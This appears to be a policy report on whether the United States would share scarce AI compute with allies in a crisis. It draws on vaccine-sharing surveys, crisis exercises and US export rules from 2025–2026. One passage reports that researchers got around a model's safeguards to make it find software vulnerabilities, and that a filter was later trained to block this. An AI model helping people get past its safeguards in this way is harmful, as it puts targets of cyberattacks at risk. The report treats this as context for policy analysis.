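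Checks alone did not secure compliance, as Australia's oil reserves show. It is unknown whether penalties would have, because no agreement with a serious penalty has been tested. Escape clauses are also hard to judge. The agreements with easy exits have the better record, but that may only be because they required so little of governments.

These are patterns, not measured effects, because there are only about half a dozen agreements and some of them responded to the same crisis. The patterns are also skewed because states sign what they expect to keep. A government that would refuse to share in an emergency usually leaves itself a way out or never signs. If allies pressed Washington into a stricter compute agreement than it wanted, the good record of oil releases would be little help in predicting whether that agreement would hold.

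The oil model would need changes in any case, because computing time can't be stored and a reserve of idle chips would be expensive and soon out of date. The other half of the IEA treaty, the compulsory cut in consumption, is a closer fit for compute. The United States has about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and the EU has under 5%. If American users gave up 7% of theirs, as the treaty's first stage requires for oil, that would free about 5% of the world total and could roughly double what Europe has. Much of it could come from pausing training runs, which can resume later, but a government racing for a decisive capability would be least willing to pause those.

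## Surveys, experiments and crisis exercises

Elected governments consider voters when they decide how much to give an ally. If voters insist on being served first, a promise of compute to an ally may fail even when officials want to keep it. Surveys from the Covid-19 pandemic suggest that voters in rich countries usually wanted people at home to come first, but that many would have accepted sharing earlier than their governments did. The closest evidence for AI is much weaker and comes from exercises in which people act out a crisis.

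### How much nationality counts

In April 2021, 67% of Americans in one survey wanted enough vaccine for the United States "even if it means people in developing countries need to wait longer". That answer doesn't show how much else they would give up to put Americans first. A conjoint experiment can estimate this because it makes people choose between options whose features vary at random.

Nair and Peyton (2022), in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, showed the same 1,751 Americans five pairs of imaginary people and asked which person in each pair should be vaccinated. Nationality, age, occupation, medical risk and several other features varied independently. One pair might be a young American at low risk and an elderly Canadian at high risk. A respondent could have many reasons for a single choice, but over many pairs the Americans and the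 foreigners are equally old and equally ill on average, so if respondents choose Americans more often, nationality must be the reason.

When one candidate was American and the other foreign, being American raised the chance of selection by 20 percentage points, so Americans were chosen about 60% of the time. Being at high rather than low risk of serious illness raised it by 19 points. Low-risk Americans were therefore chosen 52% of the time and high-risk foreigners 49%.

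Candidates from allied countries got no special treatment. Compared with Americans, candidates from the eight foreign countries lost between 13 points (South Africans) and 26 points (Chinese), and Canadians and Australians did no better than South Africans.

An ally may get more help because it is in need than because it is a friend. A Danish hospital under cyberattack would have a strong claim to chips that an American firm uses to write advertisements, but a weaker claim to chips needed by an American hospital that is also under attack. People sympathise more easily with a patient than with a request for data-centre capacity, though, so need could have less effect on how compute is shared.

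### What voters would share

Clarke, Roope and colleagues (2021), in *Public opinion on global rollout of COVID-19 vaccines*, asked people in seven rich countries whether they supported donating some of their country's doses to poor countries. Support ranged from 48% in France to 56% in Canada, while 15–26% opposed any donation. Most of the others had no opinion. Respondents only weakly supported giving a vaccine first to the country that developed it. The argument that Americans deserve first claim on AI chips because American firms designed them might not persuade many people.

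In *Public opinion on global distribution of COVID-19 vaccines*, Klumpp, Monfared and Vollmer (2022) asked Americans and Germans to divide 100 million doses between two imaginary countries. The rich country had 100 million people, while the poor one had 300 million and 15 times as many daily deaths. Equal shares per person would have given the poor country 75 million doses, but Americans gave it 53.9 million on average and Germans 57.5 million.

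Klumpp and colleagues conclude that the public favours distribution by need and equality. Respondents endorsed those principles when asked about them, but how they divided doses supports that conclusion less well. Under the average American division, the rich country got about 2.6 times as many doses per person. Some respondents explained that giving each country half seemed fair, so they may have ignored population rather than favoured the rich.

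The next version of the task gave respondents a personal stake. A vulnerable relative in the rich country was waiting for a vaccine and would get it only if the respondent took at least 10 million doses back from the poor country. About a fifth of respondents in each country surveyed did so. It is encouraging that four-fifths didn't, though the risk to their relatives was hypothetical.

The most nationalistic result comes from Germany. In *Vaccine alliance building blocks*, Vanhuysse, Jankowski and Tepe (2021) asked respondents to choose which of two international vaccine alliances Germany should join. The alliances offered enough vaccine for 15%, 40%, 70% or 100% of Germans, at a cost of €33 to €298 per household. Coverage and cost affected the choice most, while how the members divided the costs made no difference. Respondents also preferred alliances of EU members, with or without other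 developed democracies, to alliances made up mainly of other countries.

Vanhuysse and colleagues interpret this as vaccine nationalism, but their design can't show whether Germans would have taken doses from anyone, because the descriptions didn't include how much vaccine the other members would go without if Germany got more. A person who wants full coverage at home might still object to blocking a shipment to Italy to get it.

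Studies of friendship between states give mixed results. *Politics matters for individual attitudes toward vaccine donation* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Taiwanese and American respondents both preferred to donate to democracies, but that formal diplomatic relations made Taiwanese respondents 13.4 points more likely to choose a country and Americans 4 points less likely. The difference makes sense because few countries recognise Taiwan and nearly all recognise the United States. The Taiwanese result is a poor guide to how Taiwan would share chips, since its main supporters, including the United States, don't formally recognise it.

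In a second survey, Nair and Peyton found that Americans chose aid agreements that favoured US allies 47% of the time, and those that favoured the countries most at risk 53% of the time. Respondents may have assumed that most allies were rich enough to look after themselves, so the result doesn't show that they disliked helping allies. That assumption would not hold for compute.

Public opinion also differs between countries. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* covered six European countries. People in four of them favoured a candidate for vaccination from a poor country over one from their own, while Germans favoured the candidate from Germany. In *Attitudes Toward the Global Allocation of Chinese COVID-19 Vaccines*, 75.6% of Chinese respondents favoured supplying other countries before China had met its own needs. However, China had few infections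 for much of the pandemic, and respondents may have hesitated to disagree with a policy their government was promoting.

| Respondents | Date | What they decided | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,209 adults in seven rich countries | November–December 2020 | Whether to donate some doses | 48–56% yes, 15–26% no | Clarke and colleagues |
| 1,751 Americans | April 2021 | Which of two people to vaccinate | 20 points for being American | Nair and Peyton |
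| 2,285 German voters | July–August 2020 | Which vaccine alliance to join | Doses for Germany and household cost mattered most | Vanhuysse and colleagues |
| 1,000 Americans and 1,003 Germans | May–June 2021 | How to divide 100 million doses | 54% and 58% to a country with 75% of the people | Klumpp and colleagues |
| 1,532 Americans and 1,587 Taiwanese | November–December 2021 | Which of two countries should get a donation | Formal ties: −4 points in the US, +13 in Taiwan | Hsiao and colleagues |

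### Why policy was less generous than the polls

Rich countries gave away little vaccine until mid-2021, even though so few people opposed donating it. The most likely reason is timing, which Clarke and colleagues did not ask about. Someone can support a donation and still expect it to wait until everyone at home has been vaccinated.

*US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries* asked about timing during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Of the Americans who did not reject donation, 44.9% wanted to donate immediately, so that people at risk everywhere got the vaccine at the same time. Another 31.3% wanted to wait until Americans at risk had it, and 23.8% until every American who wanted it had it. If the 52% of Americans who supported donating Covid-19 vaccines were divided in the same way, only about 23% of the public would have wanted to start immediately.

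These figures also suggest that voters weren't responsible for the whole delay. Governments seem to have kept more doses, and kept them longer, than their voters required. In 2009, 76% of those asked would have shared swine flu vaccine once Americans at risk were protected. In 2021 the US government offered vaccines to all adults before its large donations began. Swine flu was milder, so people may have been more patient. But *Public opinion towards global distribution of COVID-19 vaccines* (Klumpp, Monfared and Vollmer, 2022) cites a British survey from August 2021 that found support for donating doses instead of using them as boosters at home.

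Generosity may also shrink as a shortage becomes more real. Klumpp and colleagues cite two American surveys from 2020. In July, 39.6% of respondents were willing to donate more than a tenth of the country's supply, but only 22% were in November and December. Different researchers ran the two surveys, so some of the drop may come from differences in method. In the German alliance experiment, people who felt more threatened by Covid-19 cared more about coverage for Germany and less about its price. A poll about sharing compute in a calm year would therefore probably overstate how much voters would accept during a wave of cyberattacks.

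Nair and Peyton found that support for a vaccine agreement fell by 18 points when the cost rose from $1 to $20 per American household. Support rose by 11 points when 170 countries took part instead of 20, which fits an assurance game. A president who wanted to reserve compute for allies would find it easier to win public support if Japan and South Korea had already committed chips or memory to the same scheme.

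These surveys all measure what voters would permit, not what a government will do. Respondents face no consequences for their answers, and a leader may worry more about a few angry voters than about many who mildly approve of sharing. Officials' preferences can also differ from the public's. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* reports the same conjoint experiment run on ordinary Americans and State Department employees. The officials opposed military action against other democracies more strongly than the public did. If they were also more opposed to cutting off supplies, allies would do better with officials than with voters, but nobody tested that.

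### Chips, and supplies cut off by an ally

We know of no survey experiment about withholding AI chips or access to models from an ally. American Compass, a conservative advocacy group, polled Americans about chip exports to China. It classed 39% as "China hawks", meaning that they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed Chinese investment and chip exports. That poll was about denying chips for security reasons, so the figure doesn't help predict how Americans would treat an ally such as Denmark.

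The closest experimental work is Singer's Oxford thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024). It studied which countries British people would buy sensitive technology from, and whether Taiwanese people would pay to keep their country's chokepoint in chipmaking. Singer concludes that people prefer to buy from friendly countries and will bear higher economic costs when an adversary is competing with them. This suggests voters would support an alliance on chips against China, but it doesn't show whether they would still do so if the allies were all short of the same chips.

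The evidence is better on how people react when a foreign country cuts them off. For *How Geopolitics Shapes Policy Preferences of Firms* (2026), Naoi, Ito and Jinji surveyed 1,855 Japanese manufacturers between April and June 2025, while Japan was negotiating with the United States over tariffs. Each firm read three short scenarios in which the supply of critical goods was disrupted, with the cause varied at random. For some firms the cause was the United States, China or a natural disaster, and for others it was an unnamed ally, a non-ally or a disaster.

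Across all scenarios, 47.5% of answers favoured diplomacy and aid, 46.5% favoured subsidies for domestic production and new suppliers, and only 6% favoured tighter restrictions on trade and investment. Support for diplomacy was about the same whether an ally or a non-ally had caused the disruption. Japan controls important chipmaking materials, so it could retaliate against an American cutoff, but its firms might not want it to, which would make a threat to retaliate less believable. However, only 12.4% of the firms contacted took part, and the restrictions they could choose were broader than retaliation against one country.

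Voters may be angrier than firms. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China where American protectionism reduced support for trade with the United States and for trade in general. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave similar results. People in an allied country might react less strongly because they would have more reason to look for an innocent explanation, although they would also have more trust to lose.

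### What AI crisis exercises add

RAND, an American research institute, runs exercises on crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Players act as the senior officials on the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, discuss a crisis with someone playing the national security adviser, and recommend a response. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in one year. Each run lasted two hours, and the total of over 1,400 player hours implies about 13 players per run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

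RAND has published separate reports on several scenarios. Each scenario combines an immediate threat to American national or economic security with a sign that AI is about to transform the world, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of one scenario. The reports mainly list options and gaps in preparation. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes biological early warning systems, more intelligence work and better monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI capabilities.

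This kind of exercise can show whether American officials would consider allies when discussing a restriction, and what arguments they would use. But every player represents the US government, so nobody can object on Canada's behalf. The 3M dispute over masks ended in a compromise after Canadian objections, whereas a two-hour exercise with only American players might have ended with the initial order.

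Intelligence Rising, a game that dates from 2018, includes rivals. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and AI companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, so several players control part of the supply and can react to each other. But they are all trying to develop radically transformative AI, so the rules partly build in a race. The lessons drawn from games between September 2020 and July 2024 come from a structured consultation of the three lead facilitators. They have watched enough games to describe recurring mistakes well, but the lessons rest on their judgement rather than on a count of what players did.

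Dependent states have started to run exercises too. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which draws on that exercise, urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately because some could arrive soon. For a country like Canada, an exercise could be most useful for finding out which services would fail first without American compute and what to ask Washington for in advance.

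No known count exists of how often players in any of these games withheld compute from an ally. Even if all four of RAND's runs of one scenario had ended with compute withheld, that would be weak evidence, because a committee that withholds compute 47% of the time would do so in four straight runs about one time in 20. The 13 players in a run don't count as 13 separate observations, because they hear each other's arguments and reach a recommendation together.

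Organisers of exercises could borrow the main idea of a conjoint experiment by running the same scenario many times and varying one fact at random, such as whether the ally had a signed agreement for emergency capacity. If players shared compute in 30% of runs without an agreement and 60% with one, organisers would need about 40 runs of each version, or roughly one and a half times as many as Girven's team held in a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference. An experiment of this size looks feasible, since RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations, some with international partners.

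## What governments have done with AI chips and models since 2025

Since January 2025 the US government has made a series of decisions about who abroad may have AI chips and models. In June 2026 it cut its allies off from two leading models, citing security. It restored access to the more widely used one in less than three weeks. So far, none of its rules has withheld compute from an ally on the grounds that American users were short of it. One rule does put American buyers first, but it governs sales to China.

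| Date | Act | Main type | Effect on US allies and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2025 | AI Diffusion framework | Security denial, with some bargaining | Eighteen nearly exempt, most others capped; never enforced |
| October–December 2025 | GAIN AI Act | Domestic priority | None, because Congress dropped it |
| January 2026 | Rule on H200-class chips for China | Domestic priority, as a condition for relaxing security denial | No protection for their orders |
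| June 2026 | Licences for two Anthropic models | Security denial | Lost both models at once |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for the United Arab Emirates | Sharing, probably as part of a bargain | The Emirates gained |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access and five countries | Security denial | Singapore and four others need licences |

### A ranking of allies that lasted four months

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion framework a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set it out in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models.

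The framework divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused, and all remaining countries were given quotas.

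BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second by the length of the numbers it works on. A country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota came to roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards it. Washington also bargained, offering to double a government's quota if it signed a security agreement about guarding the chips.

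The framework also limited large American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and the eighteen allies, and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. A company with a million accelerators could therefore have put at most 70,000 in Poland. Fear of diversion to China might justify the limit on Poland, but it is a weaker reason for keeping half of the chips at home, because the framework treated Canada and Japan as safe. That requirement looks more like an attempt to put domestic needs first.

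The middle group included many American allies, among them seventeen of the European Union's 27 members. The other ten were among the eighteen. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, had the same quota as countries with no American alliance. Two senior members of the European Commission said on the day of the announcement that all EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits.

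In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), and objected to treating dozens of countries as second-tier partners. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from both industry and allied governments. Both groups wanted the same thing, so the effect of the allies' complaints can't be separated from that of industry's.

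The framework is still the closest thing to an official American list of allies that would keep their access to compute, and it included Denmark and Australia. But a country's place on such a list may change. The United Arab Emirates was in the capped group in January 2025, and eighteen months later Washington gave it better terms than Singapore.

### A bill to serve American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act with support from Democrats including Elizabeth Warren. It would have given American customers a right of first refusal on advanced chips. If a Chinese company wanted 10,000 of them, Nvidia would first have had to offer them to American buyers, and could have applied for an export licence only if nobody took them. Nvidia would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not offering the foreign buyer better terms.

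Sellers could easily meet these conditions in an ordinary market, but advanced chips have been so scarce that a seller required to certify that it had no unfilled orders might never have qualified.

The bill's effect on allies depended mainly on which buyers it covered. An early draft stated a policy of restricting exports to foreign entities in general while American buyers were waiting, which would have included buyers in allied countries, such as a Danish hospital. The version that the Senate passed in October 2025, as part of its annual defence bill, covered only countries of concern, chiefly those under US arms embargoes. This version came closest to becoming law, and it spared allies only because of how senators defined "countries of concern".

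Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with foreign buyers for chips, supported the bill. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would therefore solve a problem that didn't exist. The White House pressed Congress to leave it out of the defence bill, and the final version of December 2025 did not contain it.

The episode is modest evidence of support in Congress for domestic priority. Senators voted on the provision as part of a huge defence bill, and many of them probably cared more about China than about waiting times. The companies and officials who wanted to sell abroad won even though chips were already scarce, but they might not win in an emergency.

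### The same test in the January 2026 rule

A month after Congress dropped the bill, the Commerce Department adopted a similar test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped presuming they would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began judging applications case by case. In return, exporters must meet several conditions, two of which protect American supply.

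First, the exporter must show that the sale would not delay any order for advanced chips from a customer in the United States, for use there, beyond normal waiting times. It must also certify that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Second, the total processing power of the chips sent to China may be no more than half the total for chips of the same type already shipped to American users.

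CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that the volume cap allows nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, perhaps 85% of them (1.7 million) to American users, and the cap allows half that number, or 850,000. AMD's comparable chip accounts for the rest. The cap will grow very little because American buyers have moved on to newer chips, but it could reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents if Washington also approved the older chips that fall within the rule.

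CNAS doubts that anyone can honestly meet the first condition. TSMC makes the H200 with the same four-nanometre process and advanced packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and both need high-bandwidth memory, which was sold out for the year. Each H200 for China therefore takes up capacity that an American customer might have used. But the phrase "normal lead times" gives exporters some room, because a one-year wait could count as normal if every customer already waits that long.

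Allied customers get no such protection. Suppose a hospital group in Ohio and another in Denmark are both waiting for new servers. The rule bars Nvidia from making a shipment to Shanghai if it would delay the Ohio order, but not if it would delay only the Danish one. The rule protects only customers who will use the chips in the United States, so an order from Microsoft for a data centre near Copenhagen would not be protected either.

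This measure is the clearest form of domestic priority, although US officials wrote it to limit sales to a rival, not to deprive allies. They now have a working definition of serving domestic buyers first, with paperwork to support it, and could reuse that definition for exports to any country.

The rule also involved bargaining. The day after BIS issued it, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Chips bound for China must first be tested in an American laboratory, so they incur the tariff, and the government in effect collects a quarter of their price.

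### Two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, to find and repair software flaws. Three days later the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

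The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

The government's stated reason was security, and nobody claimed that foreigners were using up a supply that Americans needed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities.

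The danger may not have justified the response. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models and put it on a national security blacklist, so some observers suspected that the government had singled the company out. If they were right, allies were affected by a domestic dispute in which they had no part, as carmakers had been by the dispute over Nexperia.

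The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But three days after the model's release, British officials needed a licence to use it.

### What the allies asked for and what they got

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, the following Monday. According to Newsday (2026), President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that the US government recognised the dangers of advanced models, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, warned that American firms would lose value if they could cut off their customers, and promised more money for French AI. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026)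 that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that diplomats then described a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access to American models, partly so that G7 countries could strengthen their cyber defences. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* cites one source as saying that the talks were mainly with Lutnick and that the partners might be either countries or companies. The difference matters a great deal to a small ally such as Denmark, where a scheme for companies might cover one bank but a scheme for countries would cover every hospital.

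In their joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and assigned work to finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The access scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended.

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees, so access now depended on a user's employer rather than their nationality. But the first organisations to benefit were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the letter did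 not cover Fable 5, the version most allied users had been using.

The government withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to more American organisations and to its international partners. The cutoff began as security denial, but access returned in the order domestic priority would have produced, with American infrastructure before foreign.

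Allied pressure probably did not end the episode. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited his officials' assessment of the remaining risk of diversion when he withdrew the controls. The concessions on record came from Anthropic, which trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models and a large allocation of compute for testing and research. This resembles Washington's settlement with 3M over masks in 2020, but it took eighteen days instead of four.

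Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, at the government's request. OpenAI said it had shared the list of those partners with the government and called the arrangement a short-term step.

### Why a model is not compute

These events are the best-documented case of an ally losing access to American AI, but a government can't run short of a model the way it can run short of compute. If a Danish bank uses Fable 5, an American bank can use it too, as long as there are enough chips to serve both. Each accelerator, however, can do only one customer's work at a time.

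Allied users also kept most of their access. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the order did not affect accelerators foreigners were renting for their own purposes. A Danish company that trained its own model on chips in Virginia could continue throughout.

A cutoff of compute might last longer than the June order because it could spare Americans. Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, so the June order hurt both, and American customers and security experts had their own reasons to demand a quick end to it. A cloud company usually knows which organisation is renting each group of chips and where that organisation is based. It could obey an order to disconnect foreign customers while serving American ones better than before, and few voters would complain.

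### The Emirates move up and Singapore moves down

In July 2026 the Commerce Department put the United Arab Emirates in the group of countries that can receive some sensitive American goods without a licence, alongside close allies such as Britain and Australia. It also gave licence-free access to named Emirati companies, including G42, an AI company whose chairman is the country's top national security official.

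The most detailed criticism is in a letter from Senator Warren, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August. She points out that the Emirates, unlike every other country in the group, belongs to none of the international export control regimes. She also cites press reports that career officials had warned against the decision because the technology could reach China, and that entities linked to the same Emirati official had invested in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and her letter asks for the administration's reasons but does not give them. One newspaper headline she cites describes the chips as a reward for supporting the United States in the war with Iran.

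If that headline is right, a government can get compute by being useful to Washington during a crisis. This is encouraging for allies with something to offer, such as bases or intelligence, but it also suggests that an ally's long record of loyalty may count for less than what it can provide at the time.

Four months later Washington tightened its rules for Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Singapore was included even though it had signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure AI supply chains, less than a year before.

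Some of the suspicion comes from trade figures. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the rest went straight to buyers elsewhere without entering the country. Many international companies place their orders through Singapore, so a gap between billing and delivery isn't proof of smuggling, but it does make the chips harder to trace.

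In response, Wong offered to help American officials inspect companies in Singapore, as his government had done in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a data-centre company. A day after the announcement, the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Inspections could help because the American objection was about diversion rather than shortage.

Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States need no licence in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. If Microsoft and a Singaporean cloud company each ordered 5,000 accelerators for neighbouring sites in Malaysia, only the Singaporean company would have to apply for a licence. This exemption is harder to explain by security alone than the rest of the rule. American companies may well be easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial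 advantage. Over time, firms that must obey the US government in an emergency would control more of the region's compute.

### Control over chips that have already left

The November rule also restricts what foreign data centres may do with American chips. Since 2009, the US government had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that could not buy an accelerator could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

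An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, and linked data centres are counted together. The requirement also applies in allied countries. Shops and social media companies can still use the chips to recommend products and posts.

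An owner may also need a licence for chips it received years ago if it later starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is also considering import restrictions and a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion, so the rule combines security denial with a threat.

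Nothing changes for most allied users. A Danish hospital can still rent accelerators in Denmark or Virginia. But the rule weakens the usual advice that a country should keep chips on its own soil to be safe from American decisions. The US government can't switch those chips off by changing a rule, but it now sets conditions on whom they serve and can punish the owner by refusing the next delivery.

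The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. In a crisis, an ally on good terms with export control officials might find that other officials are making the decision.

### Evidence of sharing

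Advanced chips have been scarce throughout this period, so every sale to an ally that Washington permits is a form of sharing, even when the ally pays the full price. By that standard the United States shares a good deal:

- In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.
- Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.
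- In September 2025 Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced a supercomputer near London with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips.

The US government also promotes such sales. CNAS describes an official programme to export complete packages of American AI technology to allies, and notes that selling chips to China could undercut the programme. The administration has mostly treated foreign demand as a chance to make money and gain influence, whereas many governments restricted mask exports in March 2020.

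These are announcements, though, and some of the chips will take years to arrive. They also haven't yet increased other countries' share of the supply. The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026 than over the whole period since 2022. Other countries were still getting more chips than before, because total production was growing fast.

The Gulf deals are an example of bargaining. In May 2025 the Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those they would get at home. This arrangement makes sense in a shortage because the foreign buyer helps pay for American capacity. Few allies can afford it. Denmark, for example, could not match Abu Dhabi's spending and would have to offer something else.

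The machines near London would keep running if shipments stopped, but Microsoft would still be subject to orders from the US government, as would any American company that owns a data centre abroad.

The US government shares its own computers on a smaller scale. The Department of Energy's INCITE programme has for years let researchers from any country compete for time on the department's largest supercomputers. The department chooses scientific projects once a year and foreign governments have no right to a place, so a country under cyberattack could not use the programme to get help within days.

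The Genesis Mission is a newer and more ambitious use of the same laboratories. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to combine the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI. The order gives no foreign government a right to use the machines, so even the closest allies have no guaranteed share, but it does direct officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration. Some commentators have complained that it left out Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, which includes cooperation on AI. The order does not mention AUKUS, but it does not exclude either country, and the complaint would be much stronger if Washington had turned down a request from one of them.

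### What China has done

China has less compute to share than the United States and has documented its decisions less openly. It responded to the January 2026 rule by discouraging purchases. According to CNAS, customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary and discussed exceptions for research. China controlled fertiliser exports in 2021 in much the same informal way.

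Beijing seems to be bargaining while also protecting domestic chipmakers. Its ambiguity sustained demand for Huawei's chips and left it something to offer before a planned summit with President Trump. The episode also shows that a government may refuse scarce compute when it fears depending on the supplier, though America's allies have so far chosen differently.

Chinese companies have shared their models more freely. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own chips. Such models offer some protection against another order like the one in June, because an order to the developer cannot withdraw copies that users have already downloaded.

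They are not yet full substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in which models attacked a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Defenders need many of the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do. Kimi K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so running it for a whole government would take a great many accelerators. An ally that lost its rented compute could still have the model but lack the hardware to run it.

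## What the law allows and what allies have been promised

In June 2026 the US government used an export licence requirement to stop foreigners from using two AI models. In a compute shortage, a president would more likely start with the Defense Production Act, because the government can use it to get the capacity it wants, while a licence requirement only restricts foreigners' use.

### A rated order for cloud capacity

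Agencies issue rated orders under Title I of the Act, and a company that can't meet all its delivery dates must fill rated orders before unrated ones. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 review by Congress's auditor, counted over 2.5 million ratings in seven fiscal years. The Defense Department, which rates all its procurement contracts, placed 84% of them. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that agencies already use ratings to buy software and IT services.

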